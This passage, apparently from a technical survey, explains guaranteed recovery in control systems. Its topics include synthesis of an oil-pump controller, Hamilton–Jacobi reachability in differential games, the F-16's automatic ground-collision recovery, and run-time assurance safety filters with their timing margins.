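*L* ≥ 5.1, *U* ≤ 24.9 and *U* − *L* ≥ 2.4

The minimum width is 2.0 litres for the noise plus 0.2 at each end, and it no longer includes a term for the grid. The conditions also show that almost the whole safe range is recoverable, since the widest stable interval is [5.1, 24.9].

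With two pump activations per cycle, the best interval is [5.1, 7.5]. Its worst-case mean volume is 7.53 litres, 5 per cent below the 7.95 of the 2009 controllers. The controller now uses formulas to calculate the switching times from the starting volume. From 6.5 litres, it runs the pump from second 3.08 to 5.08 and from 9.91 to 14.27. It first starts the pump when the volume could have fallen to 5.1 litres under the highest possible consumption. It times the second start so that the volume cannot be below 5.1 litres at second 12, after the heaviest draw. Without noise, every cycle ends at 6.3 litres, whatever the starting volume; noise widens this to between 5.3 and 7.3 litres, which is the target interval.

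A third activation lets the controller postpone some of the pumping. The best interval is then [5.2, 8.1], with a worst-case mean of 7.35 litres, 7.5 per cent below the 2009 value. Zhao and his co-authors prove that a fourth activation does not improve the result further.

Quantifier elimination takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, and the formula for the lowest mean volume was too large to solve directly. The formula was split into parts, and the ends of the interval were tried in steps of 0.1 litres. Going through all 15,400 intervals took more than ten hours on one processor. The 0.1-litre grid is less dangerous than the grid in the 2009 model because it only limits which intervals the search considers. Each controller the search finds is correct in continuous time.

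Bacci, Bouyer and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal and Robust Controller Synthesis*, turned the approach into a general method. They use *energy timed automata*, which are timed automata with one additional quantity, such as oil or battery charge, that rises and falls at different rates and keeps its value when the rate changes. Whether this quantity can stay within given bounds forever is undecidable in general, even with only two clocks. Bacci and colleagues prove that it is decidable, even with uncertain rates, if play consists of segments that each take at least some minimum time and end with all clocks reset, while the quantity carries over to the next segment. Each cycle of the machine is such a segment.

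For each segment, quantifier elimination computes a relation *U*(*w*, *a*, *b*), which holds if the controller can start at level *w* and guarantee that the level ends between *a* and *b* while staying within the bounds. An interval [*a*, *b*] is stable if *U*(*w*, *a*, *b*) holds for every *w* in it. In a small example with bounds of 0 and 5, the widest stable interval is [2, 4] if all rates are exact. An uncertainty of 0.1 in every rate and every sudden change shrinks it to [2.435, 3.635].

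The method can also find the lowest upper limit on the oil volume that still allows the system to run forever. In one version of the pump model this limit is 7.16 litres, compared with the 25.1 litres that HYDAC allowed. The stable interval in that version is [5.1, 7.16], and the worst-case mean volume is 6.15 litres, which is 22 per cent lower than with the 2009 controllers and 16 per cent lower than with the best 2012 controller.

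The 2018 model relaxes the two-second rule, so these percentages compare controllers that followed different rules. The model lets the controller turn the pump on and off once in every two-second slot, so the pump can switch much more often than HYDAC permitted. In a stricter version, which allows this only in every other slot, the stable interval is [5.1, 9.1] and the mean is 7.24 litres, 1.5 per cent below the 2012 result.

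## A vehicle pushed by wind: returning as a differential game

Starting the oil pump immediately changes how fast the level in the tank rises or falls. A vehicle's brakes affect its position only indirectly, by changing its speed, so a vehicle can be far from a wall and already be unable to stop in time. In a *differential game*, the state changes continuously, at a rate that depends on the state and on both players' choices. Rufus Isaacs developed much of the theory of these games and published a book on it in 1965, with applications to warfare and pursuit.

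### Braking against the wind

Suppose a vehicle moves along a straight line with position *x*, speed *v* and acceleration *u* + *d*. The agent chooses *u* between −1 and 1, and the wind contributes *d* between −δ and δ. The vehicle is moving away from home, at *x* = 0, toward a wall.

To stop as soon as possible, the agent brakes fully, with *u* = −1. The worst wind pushes forwards with *d* = δ, so the vehicle slows down at a rate of 1 − δ. It needs a time of *v*/(1 − δ) to stop, and its average speed during that time is *v*/2. The stopping distance is therefore

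*v*²/(2(1 − δ))

The vehicle would stop sooner in any other wind, and in this wind it would take longer to stop if it braked any other way. The results for *v* = 4 are as follows.

| Wind δ | Deceleration | Time to stop | Stopping distance | Time until back at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

The last column assumes that the agent keeps *u* = −1 after stopping and that the wind keeps opposing it. The return then takes as long as the braking did.

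If the wall is 20 units from home, a vehicle that leaves home at speed 4 can be sure of returning only if δ is below 0.6. In general, a vehicle moving towards the wall can avoid it only if its stopping distance is less than its distance from the wall. The boundary between winning and losing states is a parabola in the plane of position and speed.

At δ = 1 the wind can cancel the brakes exactly, so the vehicle can continue at speed 4 forever and no distance is long enough to guarantee a stop. When δ is just below 1, a small error in estimating the wind greatly changes the stopping distance. For example, if δ is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the stopping distance doubles to 160.

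Here one fixed manoeuvre, full braking, is the best response whenever the vehicle is heading for the wall. In most differential games the best control changes from state to state, and there is no simple formula for the boundary. The fighter aircraft in the next section also rely on a fixed manoeuvre, although it is not always the best one.

### Turning a yes-or-no question into a number

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a general method for finding the winning region. It replaces the question of whether the agent gets home with how close it gets. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning a "game of kind" into a "game of degree".

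Let *z* be the complete state, which in the example consists of *x* and *v*. The *signed distance* to home, ℓ(*z*), is the distance to the edge of the home set, with a minus sign inside the set. A second function, *c*(*z*), is negative in permitted states and positive in forbidden ones, such as those beyond the wall. The score of a play is

the minimum over all times *t* of max{ℓ(*z*(*t*)), the highest *c* up to time *t*}

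This number is negative exactly when the vehicle is inside home at some moment and has not entered a forbidden state before then. The agent tries to make it small and the opponent tries to make it large. The *value* V(*z*) is the score that results from starting at *z* when both play as well as possible. The agent's winning region is the set of states where V is negative.

"As well as possible" depends on what each side knows. If the agent had to fix its controls in advance, it could not correct for gusts, just as fixed switching times could not correct the oil level. If the opponent had to fix the wind in advance and the agent knew its choice, the agent could prepare for gusts that had not yet come. The usual definition avoids both problems by giving the opponent a *non-anticipative strategy*, which lets the disturbance depend on the agent's controls up to and including the present moment,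 but not on later ones. The value is the maximum over these strategies of the minimum over the agent's controls.

The opponent sees the agent's current move before it replies. A real gust lacks this information, but a guarantee against an opponent that has it also holds against the gust. The CMU Intent Lab notes that this advantage makes the set of unsafe states slightly larger, but has no effect if the dynamics are *separable*, meaning that the two sides' influences add up. The braking example is separable, so the worst wind is the same whatever the agent does. If the acceleration were instead the product *u* · *d*, with each factor either 1 or −1, an opponent who saw *u* could always choose the direction of motion. This is the game of matching heads and tails from the first section, except that one player sees the other's choice before making their own.

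### The equation, term by term

Suppose the agent has to be home by time 0, so that the current time *t* is negative. The value then depends on *t* as well as on *z*. With ż = *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) as the equation of motion, it satisfies the *Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality*:

max{ *c* − V, min{ ℓ − V, ∂V/∂*t* + min_*u* max_*d* ∇V · *f*(*z*, *u*, *d*) } } = 0

At the deadline, V is the larger of ℓ and *c*.

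The product ∇V · *f* is the rate at which the value changes because the state moves. The agent picks the *u* that minimizes this rate, given that the opponent will answer with the worst *d*. The term ∂V/∂*t* is the rate of change due to the approaching deadline. When the two rates add up to zero, the value stays constant under best play by both sides.

The term ℓ − V lets the agent count a visit home when it happens. Without it, a vehicle that passed through home and left before the deadline would get no credit. Mitchell (2007) explains in lecture slides that giving a player an extra input that stops the motion has the same effect. The term *c* − V keeps the value from falling below *c*, so a vehicle that hits the wall cannot make up for it by getting home later.

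Over a short time step *h*, the inequality amounts to the update

V(*z*, *t*) = max{ *c*(*z*), min{ ℓ(*z*), min_*u* max_*d* V(*z* + *h* · *f*, *t* + *h*) } }

This is the backward computation from the train game with numbers instead of sets. The inner minimum and maximum correspond to Pre, the minimum with ℓ adds the home set, and the maximum with *c* removes forbidden states.

The braking example gives an easy check. Let the wall be at *w*, and let the agent's only task be to stay clear of it, so the ℓ term drops out. With *c* = *x* − *w*, the value for a vehicle moving towards the wall is the furthest point it reaches minus *w*:

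V = *x* + *v*²/(2(1 − δ)) − *w*

The partial derivatives of this value are 1 with respect to *x* and *v*/(1 − δ) with respect to *v*. Since *x* changes at rate *v* and *v* changes at rate *u* + *d*, the value changes at rate *v* + (*u* + *d*) · *v*/(1 − δ). The agent chooses *u* = −1 and the opponent chooses *d* = δ, which gives *v* − *v* = 0, as the equation requires.

The value often has creases where it has no gradient, for example where two routes home are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use *viscosity solutions*, a definition of solution that still applies at the creases and singles out the value of the game. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, based an algorithm on a proof that the states from which a player can force play into a target are exactly the states where such a solution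 is at or below zero. The method can handle nonlinear motion and uncertain parameters. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, extended it to games with both a target and forbidden states. Earlier methods for such games worked only for linear systems or had numerical problems.

In the standard test case, which goes back to Mitchell's work, one aircraft tries to come within 5 metres of another, which tries to escape. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) uses a version in which both fly at 5 metres per second and can turn by up to 1 radian per second. Each aircraft has two coordinates and a heading, but only the differences between the aircraft matter, so the game has three dimensions instead of six. Its solution is the set of relative positions and headings from which the pursuer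 can force a collision within two seconds. From any other relative position and heading, the evader is safe for that time.

The value also provides a controller, because the agent can always apply the *u* that attains the minimum. But Gong, Li and Herbert (2025), in *Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets*, point out that while V is below zero, the agent can apply any control for a sufficiently short time. Once V reaches zero, it has to choose a control that keeps V from rising. A pilot or another program can therefore steer the vehicle most of the time, and the recovery controller takes over at the edge of the winning region.

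### Reaching home and staying there

In the worst case, the vehicle that left home at speed 4 returns at speed 4 and passes through without stopping. This still counts as *reaching* home. A *reach-avoid* task also requires the vehicle to stay out of forbidden states on the way, but it ends on arrival. Gong and colleagues note that the standard method guarantees nothing after the vehicle reaches the goal or the deadline passes.

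To stay home, the vehicle has to enter a *robust invariant set*, a set of states in which it can remain forever under every allowed disturbance. Let home be the stretch from −1 to 1. A vehicle at the centre can remain inside only if its stopping distance is at most 1, so its speed must be at most 1 for δ = 0.5 and about 0.45 for δ = 0.9. Strong wind therefore makes the set of states in which the vehicle can stay home much smaller, even though home covers the same positions.

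Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, solve both kinds of task without a deadline. Their method multiplies ℓ and *c* at time *t* by e^(−γ*t*), where γ > 0. This factor is positive, so it does not change the sign of the score, and in theory every γ gives the same winning region. Discounting makes the computation more stable. Each update over a time Δ*t* multiplies the largest error by at most e^(−γΔ*t*), so the result converges from any initial guess.

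To keep the vehicle inside home after it returns, they first compute how far from a chosen point the opponent can drive the system in the worst case, giving later deviations more weight. This produces a family of nested robust invariant sets, and they take the largest one that fits inside home. They then solve a reach-avoid game with that set as the target. The controller steers the vehicle into the set, then switches to a second control law that holds it there.

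They tested this on a simulated car whose state is two position coordinates and a heading. The car drives at a constant speed of 1 and turns by up to π radians per second, while the disturbance pushes it by up to 0.2 per second along each axis. It has to get past three obstacles to a disc of radius 1. Since the car cannot stop, it has to circle inside the disc to stay there. With the reach-avoid controller alone, the car reached the disc but then kept leaving and coming back, whereas with the two-step controller it stayed inside.

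Increasing γ from 1.5 to 10 cut the computation time on a 71 × 71 × 31 grid from 75.83 seconds to 17.96 seconds, and γ = 10,000 cut it to 1.9 seconds. But the controllers brought the car to the disc only for γ = 1.5 and γ = 3. For γ = 5 and γ = 10, the simulated trajectories ended before reaching it.

The problem comes from how the controller uses the solution. Without a deadline, a negative value means only that the agent can get home eventually, so an agent that only kept the value negative could postpone the journey forever, like the agent that waited at *s* in the first section. Li and colleagues therefore save the value after each time step of the computation and use these snapshots to make the car arrive as early as possible. A large γ makes the changes between steps so small that the solver stops too soon. In a one-dimensional test, the journey home from the edge of the permitted region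 takes 50 time steps. The solver stopped after 85 steps for γ = 1, 28 for γ = 10 and 6 for γ = 100, so the two larger values left too few snapshots for the journey.

Large values of γ also make the computed boundary less accurate. In the same test, the solver gave tiny positive values to some states near the boundary whose values should have been negative, so it missed some recoverable states. Li and colleagues' rule of thumb is to choose a γ between one and three times the *Lipschitz constant* of the motion, which bounds how much the velocity can differ between two states relative to the distance between them. This constant is 1 for the car, so the two values that worked fit the rule.

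Reaching, avoiding and staying do not cover every kind of return. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, list five standard tasks with a deadline, including being in a given set exactly *at* the deadline. They show how to solve a combined task in which the agent must either reach a target before the deadline or be in a second set at the deadline, and must stay within its constraints until then. For example, a boat might have to reach its harbour before nightfall or else be in sheltered water at nightfall. Solving the two alternatives separately could give the wrong answer, because the boat may be able to guarantee that one of them happens without being able to guarantee either in particular.

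### When a task in stages cannot be solved stage by stage

Many recoveries have stages, such as reaching a fuel station and then flying home. The natural method is to solve the last stage first, then solve the earlier stage with the last stage's winning region as its target. This always works without an opponent, but Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give an example where it fails when there is an opponent.

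Their example is abstract, but we can picture it as a balloon without an engine. It starts at kilometre 0 at noon, and the wind moves it east or west by at most one kilometre per hour. The rules are as follows:

- The balloon must pass a checkpoint, which is open between one and two o'clock anywhere west of kilometre 1.5, and again between three and four o'clock anywhere west of kilometre 2.75.
- After passing it, the balloon must not be at or west of kilometre 1.5 at any time from two to three o'clock.
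- The trip ends successfully at any place between four and five o'clock.

The balloon always succeeds. Shortly after one o'clock it is still west of kilometre 1.5, so it passes the checkpoint. If it then stays east of kilometre 1.5 from two to three o'clock, it has followed the rules. If it does not, it can be no further east than kilometre 2.5 at three o'clock, so it passes the checkpoint's second opening. That later visit can then count as the official one, which means the balloon was free to be anywhere between two and three o'clock.

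The stage-by-stage method gives the opposite answer. No state at the first opening is in the winning region of the second stage, because a west-going wind could keep the balloon in the forbidden area. The second opening is then the only target for the first stage, but a steady wind to the east puts the balloon at kilometre 3 by three o'clock, too far from that opening. The method assumes a wind to the west when it rules out the first opening and a wind to the east when it rules out the second, but a real wind can only do one or the other.

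The task allows the official visit to be chosen afterwards. If a pilot had to declare at the checkpoint whether a visit counts, the stage-by-stage answer would be correct. An engineer should therefore decide which rule the specification means before trusting either computation.

The three researchers prove that the method is exact if ending the first stage later never makes the task easier. The balloon violates this condition because passing the checkpoint later avoids the forbidden area. The condition holds if the constraints never become stricter from one stage to the next. It also holds if the task is to reach home and obey the same constraints before and after arrival. With *N* targets in a fixed order, the method solves *N* reach-avoid games. If the agent may visit them in any order, the method solves one game for every non-empty subset of the targets, which is 31 games for five targets.

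The part of the proof that shows the staged value is achievable does not use the condition. Where the condition fails, the method can therefore miss recoverable states, but it will not include unrecoverable ones. Its result is an *inner approximation*, a set contained in the true winning region. Gong and colleagues also accept an inner approximation in their method for a series of timed targets followed by a permanent stay.

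### States exactly on the boundary

*Level-set theorems* connect the value to the winning region. The theorem in the 2005 paper lacked a necessary condition, and the 2026 update by Hirsch, McEneaney and their co-authors corrects the level-set theorems for states where the value is exactly zero. Claire Tomlin is an author of both works.

In the first counterexample, a vehicle moves forward at speed 1 towards a thin post straight ahead. The agent steers sideways at any speed from −1 to 1, and the opponent adds a sideways speed of either −1 or 1. The agent can always avoid a collision, although the value at the start is zero and, according to the 2005 theorem, the opponent can force one. The agent does not steer at first. Since the opponent must push one way or the other, the vehicle soon leaves the centre line, and the agent then steers fully to that side. The opponent can at best cancel this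 motion, so the vehicle misses the post.

The opponent can make the miss as small as it likes by switching quickly between left and right. In the equation, this rapid switching counts as a push of zero. If the opponent could choose any speed between −1 and 1, it would cancel every move exactly and hit the post. The corrected theorem therefore requires the set of velocities the opponent can produce to be *convex*, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members.

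In the second counterexample, the post is the agent's target and both sides can choose any sideways speed from −1 to 1. The value is again zero, but now the opponent wins. It sees which way the agent steers in the first instant and pushes at full speed in the same direction from then on, and the agent cannot quite make up for that first movement. Some published theorems counted such states as wins for the agent because they included the edge in the target. The corrected version excludes the edge from targets but includes it in obstacles, and it counts a state with value zero as lost for the agent.

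Hirsch and colleagues do not see these errors as an immediate concern for practitioners. The errors affect only the boundary itself, and a grid computation cannot locate the boundary that precisely.

### What a grid costs

Solvers store the value at the points of a grid and update it backwards in time. With 100 points per dimension and four bytes per number, a game in three dimensions needs 4 megabytes for its million points, and a game in six needs 4 terabytes for its trillion. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so doubling the resolution in three dimensions takes about sixteen times as much computation.

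According to Weekly and Bayen, a single solution has typically taken minutes to hours, so engineers computed it in advance and stored it on the vehicle. This is risky when conditions change. If the wind in the braking example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the stored winning region is still based on a stopping distance of 16 instead of 80. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the region while the vehicle is moving. They tested it on a workstation card and on a small computer built for robots.

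| Game | Grid | Points | Solutions per second, workstation | Solutions per second, robot computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in steady wind (2D) | 200² | 40,000 | 147 | 54 |
| Two aircraft (3D) | 51³ | 132,651 | 112 | 35 |
| Two aircraft (3D) | 101³ | 1,030,301 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Pursuit with two vehicles (4D) | 31⁴ | 923,521 | 61 | 19 |
| Pursuit with two vehicles (4D) | 51⁴ | 6,765,201 | 4.5 | not given |

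They also simulated six quadcopters fighting fires in an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. The quadcopters fly at 20 metres per second, and gusts reach 30. Ten times per second, the solver computes which quadcopter could reach each place first and which places none could reach within ten minutes. Each solution takes 4 milliseconds. These results assume that the wind is known, so, unlike the others, they are not guarantees against the worst case.

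Grid solutions converge to the true value as the grid becomes finer, but on any given grid they can err in either direction. In the four-dimensional pursuit, the new solver at first found a set of losing states for the evader more than 7 per cent smaller than the one an established solver found. The two programs differed in how they treated the edge of the grid and how much they smoothed the solution. With the same settings, they agreed to within 0.6 per cent. An engineer relying on such a solution should therefore keep a margin from the computed boundary, as the oil pump's controller did at the ends of its interval.

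Weekly and Bayen stress that the exponential growth remains and that their solver only improves the constants. A six-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension would take more than a day to solve if each point took as long as in their larger aircraft game, and its 4 terabytes would not fit into the workstation card's 20 gigabytes of memory. A drone that can move and rotate freely has twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so its grid would have 10²⁴ points at the same resolution. Beyond four dimensions, engineers usually split the system into smaller parts or train a neural network to approximate the value, which a later section discusses.

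## Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves: a fixed recovery manoeuvre

A fighter aircraft moves and rotates in as many dimensions as a drone, so engineers cannot solve its full differential game on a grid. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service with the US Air Force in 2014, avoids this problem by limiting recovery to one manoeuvre, rolling upright and pulling up.

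In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the incident in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

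### Deciding when to pull up

Before Auto GCAS, engineers relied on warnings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 received six warning systems, but its accident rate did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and even a conscious pilot needs time to react. The systems therefore had to warn early, and they often did so when there was no danger. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched the systems off. An automatic system can wait longer because it does not have to allow for a pilot's reaction time.

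Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) explain the method in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*. The software repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it now rolled to wings-level and pulled up at 5 g.
2. It scans a digital terrain map ahead of the aircraft, divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path, and takes the highest point in each strip. These points form a two-dimensional terrain profile.
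3. It lays the predicted path over the profile. If they touch anywhere, the flight control computer carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

The scanned area is usually a fan, which bends into any turn the aircraft is making. It becomes an octagon in a steep dive, when the aircraft could come out in any direction. The system cautiously uses the highest point in each strip, so a peak off to one side counts as if it were straight ahead. It also keeps a vertical margin above the terrain. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft, reports that engineers have adjusted these altitude buffers and the predicted paths since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unnecessary activations.

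Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and prevent collisions. If a recovery might damage the aircraft or stop the pilot from completing the mission, the system must stay inactive. Collision prevention comes last because pilots may switch off a system that annoys them, as they did with the warning systems. The pilot can also override a recovery.

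### Aircraft saved, and what the system cannot do

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes this count to Tal Galaor, head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's own figure as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, without an end date. Both counts may be out of date, because The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) says that by 2022 the system had been credited with saving 12 F-16s, along with three F-22s.

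These numbers leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they are not a success rate. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the fatal F-16 accidents in which a controllable aircraft hits the ground. Such accidents cause three quarters of F-16 fatalities. In the original test programme, which ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that Israel now plans to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy on two of its own aircraft types.

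Auto GCAS does not protect an aircraft that is landing, because it goes into standby when the landing gear is down. Griffin and colleagues report that a version for landings would probably have interrupted normal approaches. The system also relies on satellite navigation and a stored map, so it cannot avoid obstacles missing from the map. Some of its components have no backup hardware, and monitoring software blocks the recovery if these components are not working properly.

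No recovery system can save an aircraft from some states. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives the example of flying so far into a box canyon, a valley closed at the far end, that no reaction by the pilot can prevent a crash. Such a state lies outside the winning region of the full game, so recovery has to begin before the aircraft reaches it.

### Checking one strategy instead of all of them

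In the full game, a state is recoverable if some strategy gets the aircraft to safety from it against every allowed disturbance. A system like Auto GCAS fixes one strategy π in advance and checks only whether π succeeds. Let *W*, the winning region, be the set of recoverable states, and let *S*(π) be the set of states from which π succeeds against every allowed disturbance. Every state in *S*(π) is also in *W*, so *S*(π) is an inner approximation of *W* that may leave out some recoverable states.

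This check takes much less computation than a grid solver, which compares all possible controls at every grid point. It follows only one manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, so adding dimensions makes the prediction take longer to calculate but does not multiply the number of states to consider.

The choice of manoeuvre determines how much of the winning region is lost. In the braking example from the previous section, full braking is the best strategy, so fixing it in advance loses nothing. Suppose instead that the backup brakes at half strength. At speed 4 with a wind of δ = 0.25, full braking stops the vehicle in 10.7 units and half braking in 32. If the wall is 20 units away, the vehicle can still stop in time, but it fails the check because the check assumes half braking.

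A backup manoeuvre can also be strong but go in the wrong direction. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 200 metres per second towards a rock tower that is 200 metres wide and rises 400 metres above its path. A 5 g pull-up clears the top only if it begins about 800 metres away. A level 5 g turn misses the tower if it begins about 500 metres away, including half a second to roll into the turn. Between those distances, the aircraft can still avoid the tower by turning but not by climbing. A system that checks only the pull-up has to take over at 800 metres, 1.5 seconds before a pilot who planned to turn would need to act.

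The check therefore causes some unnecessary interventions by rejecting recoverable states. A designer can reduce such interventions by using a stronger manoeuvre, or by checking several and intervening only when the last of them is about to stop working. A state is recoverable if any one of the manoeuvres succeeds, so the larger set of accepted states is still an inner approximation.

The F-16's check predicts a single path and adds a margin instead of examining every possible disturbance, so it does not prove that the aircraft can recover. If the margin does not cover the errors in the prediction, the navigation and the map, the system may accept a state from which the pull-up fails.

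### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, in which a simple, trusted mechanism supervises an unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe its parts. The *primary controller* does the normal work and may be a person, a neural network or any other program. A *monitor* tracks the state and the primary controller's commands, and a verified *backup controller* replaces or changes those commands when necessary. Engineers also call the mechanism a *safety filter*, because commands must pass through it before reaching the machine.

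Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains the states that currently break no rule, from a *safe set*, in which a given controller can keep the system for ever. A vehicle that has not yet hit a wall but can no longer stop in time is in the constraint set but in no safe set. The largest safe set is the *viability kernel*, which corresponds to the winning region when the task is to avoid forbidden states for ever. A fixed backup usually gives a smaller safe set.

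The monitor can keep the system in the backup's safe set by checking one step ahead. It lets the primary controller's next command through only if the backup would still succeed afterwards. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, and it can still succeed because the previous check established that it would. This holds at every step as long as the system starts in the safe set.

This argument holds for any primary controller, so the primary controller is in effect on the environment's side of the game. If the backup leads home, the filtered system therefore has forced return, because the backup succeeds from every state the system can reach, however badly the primary controller behaves. Engineers can also replace the primary controller without repeating the proof, which makes the approach attractive for neural networks, since they are hard to verify directly. A later section covers filters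 for language models.

The two main designs are the *Simplex architecture*, in which the monitor switches completely from one controller to the other, as Auto GCAS does, and the *active set invariance filter*, which changes the primary controller's command as little as safety allows. With the filter, a car drifting towards a kerb might need only a small steering correction. Both designs are only as reliable as the model, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest including uncertainty in it.

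### Proving a return within a time limit

A filter that only prevents accidents could leave the backup in control indefinitely. Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, also require the system to return to a low-risk state within a fixed time. They use four levels of risk: *safer*, *safe*, *unsafe* and *bad*. Despite its name, *safe* is the level at which the backup takes over.

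One of their examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The level depends on how much distance would remain if the car braked as hard as it could. In the main setting, the thresholds are three, two and one times the distance the car covers in a second. The table gives the resulting distances at the car's top speed of 10 m/s. From that speed, the car needs 6.25 metres to stop at its maximum deceleration of 8 m/s².

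| Level | Distance to the crossing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| safer | at least 36.25 m |
| safe | 26.25 to 36.25 m |
| unsafe | 16.25 to 26.25 m |
| bad | less than 16.25 m |

The monitor checks the level at regular intervals, called ticks. A system is *recoverable* with a recovery period of *t* ticks if, in every run that starts at "safe" or better, it never enters a bad state, even between ticks, and whenever it is at "safe", it is at "safer" or better exactly *t* ticks later.

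A proof has to cover infinitely long runs, but Nigam and Talcott show that examining one recovery period is enough, much as a proof for one cycle of the oil pump covers all later cycles. This works only if the ticks are close enough together that the system can't pass through a bad state unnoticed or jump past "safe" without triggering the backup.

The proof uses two programs, Maude and Z3. Maude generates the possible runs, using symbols for speeds and positions instead of particular numbers. Each run has a set of equations and inequalities that constrain these symbols. Z3, an automatic constraint solver, then searches for values that satisfy the constraints and violate the property. If the search is complete and finds no counterexample, the property holds for all of the infinitely many speeds and positions the scenario allows.

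Nigam and Talcott used ticks of 0.1 seconds and stopped any computation after an hour. The car recovered within five ticks but not within four. A short calculation shows why. A car at 10 m/s on the lower edge of "safe" has 20 metres to spare beyond its stopping distance. This margin stays the same under full braking, which reduces the distance to the crossing and the stopping distance equally. For the level "safer", the margin must be at least three times the distance covered in a second, so the car must slow to 6.7 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 0.42 seconds, just over four ticks. When they raised the factor for "safer" from three to five, five ticks were no longer enough. By the same calculation, the car would need 0.75 seconds.

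They also allowed the sensed position of the pedestrian to be wrong by up to a fraction of the distance. The car still recovered within five ticks when the error was at most 10 or 12.5 per cent, but not when it could reach 33 or 50 per cent. Their first definition of the levels failed even with perfect sensors, because the thresholds almost coincide when the car is moving very slowly. The proof succeeded only after they counted low speeds and large distances as "safer".

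The second example, a car following another on a motorway, was harder. With levels based on time gaps, the car did not recover within five ticks in any of the three settings. With levels based on an established formula for safe following distance, it recovered within two ticks if the car in front braked at no more than 2 m/s². When the front car could brake at 5 m/s², a cautious backup failed with two, three and four ticks, but a backup that always braked as hard as possible succeeded with two. So a failed proof for one backup does not mean that the car cannot recover. The successful proof is incomplete, because the separate check that the ticks are close enough together did not finish within the hour.

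### When the filter should take over

A filter that waits until the vehicle reaches the edge of the winning region interferes as little as possible, but real controllers act only at intervals. The vehicle may cross the edge between two updates, and the backup then starts too late. Engineers often add a margin by trial and error, but Borquez (2026) calculates one in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*.

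The method starts with the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable in the worst case. It adds every state from which the vehicle could enter that set before the next update, assuming that the primary controller and the disturbance both push the vehicle towards that set. Both therefore minimise the same value, and a standard Hamilton–Jacobi solver can compute the result.

Borquez tested the method on a simulated car that drives at 0.3 metres per second through an enclosure with four round obstacles. The primary controller ignores the obstacles, so only the filter can prevent collisions. The table shows the results of 100 runs for each combination of filter and update interval. Depth is the farthest the car went into an obstacle during a run, given as the median over the failed runs.

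| Update interval (s) | Safe runs, usual boundary | Safe runs, expanded boundary | Depth, usual (mm) | Depth, expanded (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 67 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 82 | 27.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 85 | 35.7 | 16.3 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 86 | 46.1 | 12.1 |

The expanded boundary prevented most collisions, but between 14 and 33 runs in 100 still failed. The paper's safety proof assumes that the backup, once active, can keep the car out of the unavoidable-collision set. That set comes from a model in which the backup can change its steering at every instant. In the simulation, the backup must hold each steering command until the next update, as the primary controller does. The grid may also have contributed, since its points are 20 millimetres apart and the median depths with the expanded boundary are all smaller than that.

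Surprisingly, the expanded filter did better with longer intervals. Borquez thinks this is probably because the margin grows with the interval and is sized for a primary controller that steers towards danger as fast as possible. The primary controller in the test merely ignored the obstacles, so part of the margin was left to cover the backup's delays. For a reliable guarantee, the calculation of the safe set would need to include those delays, and Borquez suggests computing the set directly for a controller that acts at intervals.

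## Robots with many dimensions: approximate solutions and what can be certified

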